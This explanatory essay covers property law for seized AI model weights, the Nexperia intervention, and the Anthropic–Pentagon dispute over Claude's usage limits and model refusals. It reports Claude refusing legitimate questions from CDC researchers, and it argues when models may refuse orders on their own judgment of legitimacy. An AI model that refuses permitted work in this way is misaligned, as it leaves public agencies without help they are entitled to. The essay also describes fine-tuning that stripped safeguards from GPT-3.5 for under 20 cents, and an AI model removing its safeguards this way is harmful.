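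## Whether seizing an AI system gives the taker a lawful title to it

A foreign unit that copied the weights from the Norwegian data centre could run the model as well as the American company does, but it would not own the model. Seizing something gives the taker *possession*, meaning physical control. *Ownership*, or title, is the legal right to keep a thing, sell it and exclude others from it. A person can also have a right to operate something they do not own, as a company does when it rents a server. A government can direct how a company uses its property without owning that property, as the American Defense Production Act sometimes allows.

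Ownership of weights is less straightforward than ownership of servers. Copyright protects human authorship, so it may not cover weights, which a computer sets during training. Trade secret law fits better. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, American judges accepted that trade secrets can be property, but said that an owner who discloses a secret without requiring confidentiality loses the right. English courts have been more reluctant to treat information as property. In 1978 judges held that a student who read a stolen examination paper, meaning to return it, had not stolen the information in it. Copying weights while leaving the original in place is much the same. A British statute of 2025 allows some digital things to be property, but leaves the courts to decide which.

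A coup does not change the title to a system the state already owns. The officers who changed the passwords to their country's AI system would possess it, but the state would still own it. Their dispute with the elected president would be about who may act for the state.

### When a state may expropriate foreign property

*Expropriation* is a state's compulsory taking of private property. Norway, for example, may expropriate an American company's data centre on Norwegian soil. International law is usually said to require that the taking serve a public purpose, not discriminate against foreigners, follow a lawful process and come with compensation.

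Governments have argued most about compensation. In *Banco Nacional de Cuba v. Sabbatino* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court observed that few questions in international law divided opinion as much as the limits on taking foreigners' property. The United States wanted "prompt, adequate, and effective" payment. Communist countries generally recognised no duty to pay, though they often paid something. Some newly independent countries doubted that they were bound by rules they had never accepted. The UN General Assembly had settled on the vaguer phrase "appropriate compensation" in 1962. Most modern investment treaties require compensation at market value, but countries without such a treaty can still argue for less.

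The compensation for a model could vary widely. Suppose a company spent $100 million on training, and investors expect profits from the model worth $2 billion today. Norway might offer the training cost, while the company would demand the market value. If a competitor released a better model for free the following month, the market value might fall close to zero, so the parties would also argue about the valuation date. If Norway took only a copy and let the company keep operating, the company would lose its exclusive use of the model, and that loss is harder to price than a building.

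A state that takes over a model and its paying customers may also owe compensation for the customers' contracts, by analogy with a 1922 arbitration. In 1917 the United States had requisitioned ships that American yards were building for Norwegian owners. It argued that it had taken the ships and not the contracts, but the tribunal treated the contracts as property too and awarded Norway about $12 million.

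### Property inside the taking state

A government that breaks these conditions may still get a title that foreign courts respect. The Sabbatino case began in July 1960, when the United States cut Cuba's sugar quota and Cuba responded by taking the property of American-owned companies. An American broker had already agreed to buy sugar from one of them, and the sugar was being loaded onto a ship off the Cuban coast. Cuba would not let the ship leave until the broker signed a new contract with a Cuban state bank. The broker signed, sold the sugar, and refused to give Cuba the roughly $175,000 it received.

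Two lower courts ruled against Cuba because the taking was retaliatory, singled out Americans and offered no adequate payment. The Supreme Court reversed them under the *act of state doctrine*, which bars American courts from examining the validity of a recognised foreign government's taking of property within its own territory, unless a treaty or similar agreement supplies the rule. The justices thought diplomats could get compensation for all the American owners at once, while a court could help only those whose goods happened to reach the United States. They also worried that buyers would never know whether they could safely import goods that a foreign government had expropriated.

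The court did not find that Cuba had acted lawfully. Congress disliked the result and later in 1964 passed a law requiring courts to decide many such claims, and the Cuban bank eventually lost. Judges have mostly limited that law to expropriated property that ends up in the United States. If Kenya nationalised a model on servers in Nairobi, an American court would therefore usually accept Kenya's title to those servers, but might examine it if Kenya later sent them to Virginia.

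### Property outside the taking state

A nationalisation decree is much weaker when the property is abroad. In July 1958 revolutionaries killed King Faisal II of Iraq, and five days later the new government confiscated all the dynasty's property. Iraq sued for the $55,925 and 4,008 shares in a Canadian investment fund that the king had held at a New York bank, but it lost.

Writing for a federal appeals court, Friendly (1965) held in *Republic of Iraq v. First National City Bank* that American courts give effect to a foreign confiscation of property in the United States only if it is consistent with American law and policy. The confiscated assets belonged to a king of Iraq, and his nationality entitled Iraq's decree only to consideration. Friendly thought that confiscating an individual's assets without payment was contrary to American policy, "even if he wears a crown". According to Syfert's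 *Repub. Of Iraq v. First Nat'l City Bank*, a page in a database of legal citations, a federal court in Massachusetts in 2015 repeated the distinction between property inside and outside the taking state.

Governments can agree to a different result. When the United States recognised the Soviet Union in 1933, the Soviet government assigned it the American assets of Russian companies that the Soviets had nationalised. American courts gave effect to the Soviet decrees because the president had made them part of American policy. Iraq had no such agreement, and the State Department left the courts to decide who owned the king's money.

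### Where a copy of the weights is located

Under these rules, a court must decide where the property is, which is easy for sugar but harder for a file. Friendly faced a similar problem, since a bank balance has no physical location. He asked whose courts could make the bank pay. As far as he could tell, only American courts could, so he treated the money as being in the United States. He left open what would happen if the bank had also had an office in Iraq.

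No leading case applies this test to model weights, but it works reasonably well by analogy. If a cloud company keeps a file on a machine in England and only English courts can order the company to hand it over, the copy is in England. The answer is less clear if the company also has an office in Nairobi, where a judge could threaten its local staff with prison. American law lets prosecutors order American cloud companies to produce data they control on foreign servers. Such an order does not transfer title, but it shows that courts in two countries may be able to compel the same company.

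Encryption creates another difficulty, because a file in England is useless without its key, and the only person with the key may be an engineer in Nairobi. A developer may also split the weights between two data centres so that neither has a complete copy. A court would do best to start with the machine's location, because outsiders can check it and the owner cannot change it by flying an engineer abroad. The court could separately order whoever has the key to hand it over.

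*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with the foreign oil companies that operated in the Middle East in the twentieth century. It notes that the comparison is imperfect because oil production is tied to the oil's location. A government that nationalises an oil field gets all the oil in it, whereas one that nationalises a model may get only one of several copies.

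### A nationalised developer with copies in three countries

Suppose American investors own a company in Nairobi that has developed a frontier model. The company keeps one copy of the weights on its own servers in Nairobi and a second on servers in England that it rents from a British cloud firm. Its American subsidiary holds a third copy in Virginia. Kenya's parliament then nationalises the company.

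Kenya can take the *shares*, because the company exists under Kenyan law. The investors lose their ownership and gain a claim for compensation. Kenya appoints new directors, and the company keeps all its property, including property abroad. This may let Kenya reach foreign assets that a decree could not. After Spain expropriated the Rumasa business group in 1983, the House of Lords let one of the group's English companies, by then under Spanish state control, sue in England to recover its trademarks. The judges reasoned that the company was asserting its own rights, so allowing the claim did not enforce the Spanish decree.

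American courts have been less willing to let a government benefit in this way. In 1960, Cuba put its own managers in charge of several cigar makers. Importers in the United States still owed money for earlier shipments, and American judges held that this money belonged to the former owners. Kenya's new directors would have trouble taking over the Virginia subsidiary if Kenya had paid the investors nothing, but if Kenya had paid market value, an American court would have much less reason to stop them.

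The *servers* in Nairobi go with the company. Those in England belong to the cloud firm. The Kenyan company only rents them, and the contract may let the cloud firm cancel if control of the company changes. The servers in Virginia belong to the subsidiary.

Who owns the *copies* depends on what Kenya's law takes. If it takes only the shares, the company keeps its rights in the copies, and the dispute is over who may direct the company and its subsidiary. If the law instead claims "all copies of the model, wherever located", Kenya would get title to the Nairobi copy. An English court normally would not enforce the law against the copy in England, and under *Republic of Iraq* an American court would probably leave the Virginia copy with the old owners unless Kenya had paid for it.

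Timing would matter too. If an employee sent the weights from Nairobi to Virginia before the law took effect, the law would not cover the new copy, but if she sent them afterwards, Kenya could claim that she had copied its property.

Kenya and the former owners might then both run the same model, each with a title that some courts recognised. Something similar happened to Havana Club rum after Cuba nationalised the distillery in 1960. Bacardi, which bought the rights of the distillery's former owners, sells rum under that name in the United States, and a partner of the Cuban state sells it elsewhere. Sharing a rum's name poses little danger, but both holders of a dangerous model would have to keep it secure. Kenya would do better to offer compensation in return for the other copies and a promise to delete any that remained.

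### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

In 2025 the Netherlands showed, in the case of Nexperia, how far a state can control a foreign-owned company without taking title to it. Nexperia makes basic chips for cars and electronics, and the Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia does not develop frontier AI, but like many AI developers, it has its head office in one country and essential operations in another.

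The Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act on 30 September 2025, for the first time since 1952. The government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) cited concerns that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had improperly transferred assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order* reports that the order barred Nexperia and its 30 entities worldwide from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year. Normal production could continue.

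On 7 October, the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears company disputes, intervened separately at the request of some of Nexperia's board members. It suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. The court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* says that the shares "are and remain the property of Yuching Holding", a Wingtech subsidiary. Yuching has lost its voting majority, but it kept one share so that it could attend shareholders' meetings and receive information.

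China blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China in October. Honda had to stop making some cars, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Beijing lifted the ban after Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. The court's measures stayed in place, and on 11 February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been run. The government says the court case is independent of the minister's order, but ANP's *Staat pleit voor verlengen ingreep ondernemingskamer bij Nexperia* reports that the government's lawyers had urged the court to investigate.

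Wingtech sued in Dongguan, China, in May, asking for 8 billion yuan and the return of its control over Nexperia. In August the court froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets, along with stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia then sued Wingtech in the Netherlands for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

In the latest court decision, on 11 November 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to interfere in Nexperia's business. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech also had seven days to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. In one of them, Wingtech sought all of Nexperia's shares free of charge if the Dutch investigation went ahead. Most breaches carry a fine of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total. According to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal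 Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China.

It is harder to say whether this amounts to expropriation than the court's answer suggests. In a 1984 case about an engineering firm in Iran, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal held that a government's appointment of a manager can amount to taking property if the owner loses its basic ownership rights for more than a short time. The tribunal gave more weight to the effect on the owner than to the government's intention or the legal form. By November 2026, Wingtech had been without its votes for thirteen months, and its share price had fallen by more than 70% that year.

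The Dutch side has the better argument for now. A court imposed the measures to deal with suspected mismanagement and can lift them, which would give Wingtech's subsidiary its votes back. That argument will weaken if the investigation goes on too long, and would largely fail if the officials sold control of Nexperia against Wingtech's will without proper payment. They are exploring interest in a majority or minority stake, but deny that they are preparing to sell a majority.

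The Dutch measures were much less effective in China. The officials admit that Wingtech now controls Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries, and Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace them. Nexperia's Chinese factory complained that head office had stopped sending it wafers, the silicon discs from which it makes chips. An AI developer could split more easily, because a foreign branch with a full copy of the weights and enough computers would need nothing more from head office to keep the existing model running.

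### What changes in war

An army at war has some rights to property that a government does not have in peacetime. Under a long-standing rule, military equipment captured from the enemy in battle belongs to the capturing state, not to the soldiers who captured it. An *occupier*, an army in control of enemy territory, has narrower powers under the regulations annexed to the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907. Courts treat these regulations as binding on all states.

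| Property | What the army may do | Does it get title? |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy military equipment captured in battle | Keep and use it | Yes |
| The enemy state's movable property with a military use, in occupied territory (Article 53) | Seize and use it | Generally yes |
| The enemy state's buildings and land (Article 55) | Use them and preserve their value | No |
| Private munitions, and private equipment for communications or transport (Article 53) | Seize it, then return it and pay compensation at the end of the war | No |
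| Other private goods and services (Article 52) | Requisition what the occupying army needs, and pay | Usually only for goods it buys or uses up |
| Neutral property within the army's reach | Requisition it in an emergency, and pay in full | Usually no |

Suppose a foreign army occupies the part of Norway where the data centre is. If the Norwegian state owns the building, the occupier may use it but not sell or strip it. The occupier may keep Norwegian military servers. The American company's servers are private, so the occupier would have to rely on Article 52 or the second part of Article 53.

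Article 52 allows requisitions only for the needs of the occupying army and in proportion to the country's resources. The army could requisition computing time to manage its food supplies, but could not ship the servers home to help its own technology companies. It also could not force Norwegian engineers to run a model that selected Norwegian targets, because the article forbids making inhabitants take part in operations against their own country.

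Lawyers would argue about whether the servers count as "munitions of war" under Article 53. In the closest case, Japan took crude oil from Dutch companies' wells in Sumatra during the Second World War, and British forces later found some of it in Singapore and claimed it as captured enemy property. In 1956 a Singapore court ruled that the companies still owned the oil. The court reasoned that crude oil in the ground was not a munition, because an army could not use it until someone had extracted and refined it, and that Japan had taken the oil for its whole war economy. By analogy, a finished targeting model on a private server looks more like a munition than a general-purpose model that needs months of further training does.

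A state that takes property as part of an unlawful war cannot give itself good title by decree. Iraqi forces took ten Kuwait Airways aircraft to Iraq in August 1990, and Iraq transferred them by decree to its own airline. In 2002 the House of Lords refused to recognise the transfer because it was part of a flagrant breach of the UN Charter, even though the aircraft were in Iraq at the time of the decree, which would normally have favoured recognition. An invader that took the Norwegian servers home and nationalised them there would face the same objection in an English court.

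*Angary* is the right of a country at war to requisition neutral property. In March 1918 the United States used it to take over more than eighty ships of the neutral Netherlands that were in American ports. It paid for their use and returned the ships that survived after the war. States have rarely invoked angary since, and lawyers question how much of it survives. If the right still exists, a country at war might requisition a neutral company's servers on its own territory for as long as the emergency lasted. It could not use angary to take a copy of the company's model weights from a data centre in the neutral country.

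### Whether weights are property under the rules of war

No court has decided whether model weights are property under the Hague Regulations, whose drafters were thinking of horses, railways and telegraphs. The *Tallinn Manual* reports that most of its experts thought data was not property under the rules on occupation, though a minority disagreed. The physical drive that holds the weights is certainly property, but whether the weights are too can only be argued by analogy.

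Captured codebooks are one analogy for a seized AI system. In May 1941 the British navy took an Enigma cipher machine and documents from the German submarine U-110. Britain owned the captured machine and freely used what it learned from the documents. The Hague Regulations also allow armies to take the measures they need to obtain information about the enemy. An army that captured an enemy military server could therefore probably study and run the model stored on it. This reasoning is weaker for a private company's model, because running a commercial product for profit has little to do with learning about the enemy.

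If weights are not property, an occupier could copy a private model without paying for it, but would not acquire a title that it could sell or enforce against others. If weights are property, the occupier would have to pay for them or eventually return them. Treating weights as property is fairer to the company, because copying a file in a way that destroys its commercial value does as much harm as taking the drive. It also fits the purpose of the regulations, which was to stop armies from living off private owners without paying them.

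Returning the drive that holds the weights would not be enough, because the occupier could keep another copy. A peace treaty should require the occupier to delete every copy and any model it had trained from the weights, and to let inspectors check that it has done so. The treaty should also set compensation for the company's loss of exclusive control.

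## Whether developers and AI models may refuse a government's order

The Hague Regulations forbid an occupying army from forcing Norwegian engineers to run a model against Norway, but they do not protect a company from its own government. If the US government wanted the American company's model for a military operation abroad, the company could decline to sell it, sell it on conditions, or train the model to refuse certain requests. Anthropic sold its models to the Pentagon on conditions, and in 2026 the two had a dispute over those conditions.

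### The case for each side

Voters can remove a president who misuses the army, and Congress can cut off funding, but neither can dismiss the chief executive of an AI company. If suppliers choose which lawful missions to supply, they take part of the decision about national defence away from elected officials. A commander also needs to know before an operation starts that the tools will keep working. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to President Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a vendor becoming essential to military missions while reserving control over lawful uses.

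The company's supporters reply that the law lets governments do many things without obliging anyone to help. Some American states may lawfully execute prisoners, but in 2016 the drug company Pfizer barred the sale of its products for lethal injections. A developer may also know more than a general about how its model fails. In practice, "lawful" often means approved by the government's own lawyers. Before the capture of Maduro, the Justice Department's lawyers reached no definite conclusion on whether international law allowed it.

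A government's approval does not always protect a supplier. In 1946 a British military court sentenced the German businessman Bruno Tesch to death for supplying the SS with poison gas that he knew would be used to kill prisoners.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote during the dispute that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Thayer accepts that a company may walk away, so the remaining disagreement is about whether a company may stay a supplier on its own terms, and what the government may do to it if the two cannot agree.

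### The two limits Anthropic kept

The fullest account of the facts is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a version called Claude Gov. The contract allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model or stop prohibited uses.

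The surveillance limit protected only Americans. The Pentagon could have used Claude to sort through the telephone records of everyone in Nairobi without breaking that limit.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous killing. Amodei argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said on television in November that the terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But according to the court's account, only two limits were still in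 dispute when the talks failed.

The Pentagon had reportedly used Claude in the Maduro operation in January. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper article, attributes this to Al Jazeera but does not explain what the model did. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, which the court does not name in its description of the incident. The incident is poor evidence that Anthropic claimed a veto, because Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

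Michael made a better point about a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The offer would have made the terms more flexible, but an officer under attack could hardly rely on someone at Anthropic answering the phone.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If the company refused, he would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, a supplier whose products could expose government systems to sabotage or disruption. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without its limits on use.

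### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, plainly lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before its other orders. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime. In March 2020 Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators. A president could probably use the same power to make Anthropic supply the Pentagon before other customers with a version of Claude that it already sells.

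No court has decided whether the government can use the Act to remove conditions from a sale. The regulations let a company reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its two limits were such terms because its policy for Pentagon work had always included them. The government could answer that "terms of sale" covers matters such as price, and that any supplier could otherwise escape the Act by writing its objections into a contract.

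An order to retrain Claude would be even more doubtful, because Anthropic would have to make something it had never sold. The ventilator order gives the government some support, since General Motors was new to that business, but the company was already preparing to enter it. Anthropic might also claim that training a model is expression protected by the First Amendment. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the courts never settled the question.

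The Act once let the president requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. Seizing the model's weights would therefore have required a different law.

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Act. Trump also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help while agencies phased Claude out, but there is no public sign of a prosecution. Even a valid order under the Act would bind only the company. It might compel Anthropic to supply a model for a raid on Caracas, but it would not count as Venezuela's consent to the raid.

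### Two designations and two rulings

On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and four days later he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the difference in the statutes' wording helped produce opposite results in court.

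| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling in 2026 | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Position in early December | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force, rehearing requested |

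The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The government had stopped arguing that the company had a back door into Claude on military systems, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract that "we are very close here".

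The Washington court asked whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. The majority held that the 2018 statute can apply to a supplier without a hostile motive, but the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the statute requires one.

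The refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. They still show that a model can obstruct legitimate public work without anyone intending it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority also relied on Anthropic's ability to influence Claude through training and, in theory, updates. This is a real concern because tests can miss a hidden fault, but it applies to every developer. Anthropic differed from other developers by refusing a contract term, and the majority accepted that refusal as the reason for the designation. Under that ruling, an American company with no hostile intent can be treated as a security risk for insisting on limits the Pentagon does not want.

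On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former security officials supported the company, warning that developers would avoid adopting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026), but the court does not appear to have decided by early December.

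The litigation has not been about forcing the Pentagon to keep using Claude. In a March order temporarily blocking the government's measures, Judge Lin (2026) wrote that the Pentagon remained free to switch to other providers. As of September, it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

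### Refusals trained into Claude

A contract limit works only if the customer respects it or a court enforces it, whereas a refusal trained into the model takes effect when someone makes the request. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, sets out when the company's general-access models should refuse. It ranks support for human oversight above ethics, because training may have given the model bad values that people need to correct, but specifies that this support does not mean blind obedience, even to Anthropic.

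When a request could help someone gain or keep exceptional power, the constitution directs Claude to consider whether that power is legitimate. One consideration is *process*, meaning whether people gain power by methods widely accepted as fair, such as elections, or by fraud, coercion or evading constitutional limits. Another is *accountability*, meaning whether courts, voters and other institutions can still check or remove them. A third is *transparency*, meaning whether they act openly or rely on concealment.

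The officers who changed the passwords before an elected government took office would do badly on process and accountability. They announced what they were doing, so transparency would count slightly in their favour. Claude's constitution compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation people seizing power have usually needed, and it applies the same test to requests from Anthropic.

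The constitution also limits how Claude may refuse. Claude may object and decline to take part, but it should not deceive the people overseeing it, sabotage their work or resist being shut down. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, it should stop helping and become passive.

That instruction would give little protection against a foreign unit that copied the weights from Norway. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A government with its own copy of a model could probably remove its refusals too, although newer models may be harder to alter. Anthropic also acknowledges in the constitution that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the document, so a military customer might receive a model that follows different rules.

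### How OpenAI's rules differ

OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. Its late 2025 versions rank OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the business using the model, then those from the individual user. The document rules out helping with war crimes, persecution, mass surveillance and efforts to erode participation in civic life. It also tells models not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality, for example by reporting a user to the authorities on their own initiative.

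The Model Spec mainly lists forbidden harms and, unlike Anthropic's guidance, has no set of questions for judging whether a claim to power is legitimate. During a coup, an official might ask a model to transfer control of the tax database to a new administrator. Because the request looks like routine office work, a model checking it against a list of harms could miss the problem. Anthropic's questions might help the model notice it, but only if the model correctly judged who was entitled to govern. Relying on that judgment also makes the model more likely to refuse a legitimate order.

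### Models that follow laws and treaties

A developer could instead train models to follow rules set by legislatures and governments. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) should refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. The proposal addresses the danger that a government could replace officials who would refuse to commit a crime with software that would commit it.

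An American AI agent that followed only American law might still have helped with the Maduro raid, since the Justice Department thought American law allowed it. An agent that followed international law would have had much more reason to refuse. But international law might give it little guidance on copying model weights from Norway, because the African Union would consider that a breach of sovereignty and Britain would not.

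*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments agree on an *AI-guiding treaty* and configure their agents to follow instructions except where these would breach its text. The treaty might forbid agents to enter listed national networks or help with a coup. A government could then get some assurance about a rival's agents without inspecting every instruction the rival's officials gave them. Under the proposal, an agent's acts would also count as those of the state that deployed it, so the state could not escape responsibility by blaming its software.

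AI agents would have to interpret the treaty, either under the ordinary rules for treaties or under special rules with a tribunal to settle disputes. Verifying that they follow it may be harder. The United States, for example, could show Chinese inspectors an agent that followed the treaty while running another elsewhere that did not.

### Putting sovereignty into model specifications

A published rule could also reassure countries that fear American dominance. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest ways the United States could show that it would not threaten other states' survival even if AI gave it the power to. One is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, such as Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. They say this would not need a major technical breakthrough. Such a rule might require a model to refuse to help overthrow a foreign government.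 Chinese officials could read the rule and test whether the public models follow it.

Patell and Guest are cautious about promises of restraint in general. They describe a *power shift problem*, in which a promise that suits the United States today may no longer suit it once AI has made the country much stronger. They also describe a *type shift problem*, in which leaders can change their aims or be replaced by new leaders. Both problems apply to a specification, since a developer can rewrite it and a government can demand an exemption for military models.

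However, complete trust may not be necessary. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may doubt whether a decisive lead is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether it would abuse that lead. If they have such doubts, modest reassurance could be enough to make a preventive attack less attractive.

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes such reassurance harder. Chinese officials have watched the Pentagon blacklist an American company for keeping two limits, one of which protected only Americans. They would reasonably doubt that it would respect a limit that protected China. If Congress wrote that limit into law and applied it to the military's own models, Chinese officials would have better evidence of restraint, because an American president would face greater consequences for breaking it.

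### A request that claims Kenya's consent

Suppose an American military team gives a model hacking tools and tells it that Kenya has consented to an operation. The model's task is to enter a Kenyan treasury server, remove an intruder's software and disable the machine that controls that software. The model would need at least the following facts.

| Fact | What the model might see | What could be wrong |
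|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | An account name and a statement of authority | Someone has stolen the account, or the officers have no orders |
| Whether Kenya agreed | A scanned letter | The letter is a forgery or concerns another operation |
| Whether the signatory could agree | A job title | The defence ministry signed for a treasury network |
| Whether the signatory's government speaks for Kenya | News reports | Two people claim to be president |
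| Whether Kenya agreed freely and knew the plan | Usually nothing | The team threatened Kenya or hid part of the operation |
| What the consent covers and whether it still applies | The team's summary | Kenya allowed monitoring only, or withdrew its consent yesterday |
| Where the controlling machine is | A network address | The machine is in Tanzania, which has agreed to nothing |

A human operator might also be deceived about these facts, but could call the embassy or ask a colleague who attended the negotiations. The model depends mostly on text and tools that the team provides. More documents would not help much, because a team willing to lie about Kenya's consent could forge those too.

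Checking consent outside the model would be safer. The two governments could both sign an electronic permit that lists the networks, permitted acts and expiry date, and Kenya could cancel it at any time. The hacking tools would connect only to networks on the list. The permit could require signatures from both the treasury and a parliamentary committee, to reduce the risk that a usurper obtained Kenya's key. Even then, a permit could not show that Kenya had agreed freely.

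Without a permit, the model could still help examine records that Kenya had already shared. It should not enter the server, and it should leave the controlling machine alone until someone has established where that machine is. But if Kenya really had asked for help, this caution might give the intruder time to empty the treasury's accounts while the Americans looked for another way to act.

### Obeying a usurper or overruling a government

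A wrongful refusal is usually easier to correct than help for a usurper. A lawful government that is refused can turn to its own staff, another supplier or a court. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, which undercuts his claim that the company was seizing a veto. If a model helps a usurper take over the army and the tax system, there may be nobody left to reverse the mistake.

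Refusal is more dangerous when a government has no substitute for the model or no time to find one. If only one model could stop a cyberattack on a country's hospitals, people could die within hours of its refusal. The danger also grows with the number of copies. One soldier who misjudges an order affects one post, but a single error in a model's training could make every copy refuse on the same day, in the power grid as well as the army, or make every copy obey a usurper.

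A good rule would reserve refusal for clear cases, such as an order to cancel an election result or arrest the legislature. When two leaders both have a plausible claim, the model should give neither new powers, just as the cloud company should freeze control of Kenya's model. A company that wants limits should state them before the sale, as Anthropic did, so that the government can buy elsewhere. Secretly altering a model during a war would be much harder to defend, because the government would have no chance to prepare.

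It also matters who writes the rule. Anthropic's questions about legitimacy are sensible, but the company chose them and decides how to train its model to apply them. American voters can at least ask Congress to decide which limits a supplier may impose and whether the Defense Production Act can override them, but Kenyan voters can't. If Kenya runs its tax office on Claude, an American company's training could determine whether the system obeys Kenya's president in a crisis, and the US government could cut off the service, as it did to foreign users in June. Before signing a contract, Kenya should agree with the supplier on which orders the model will refuse and which Kenyan court can review a refusal.
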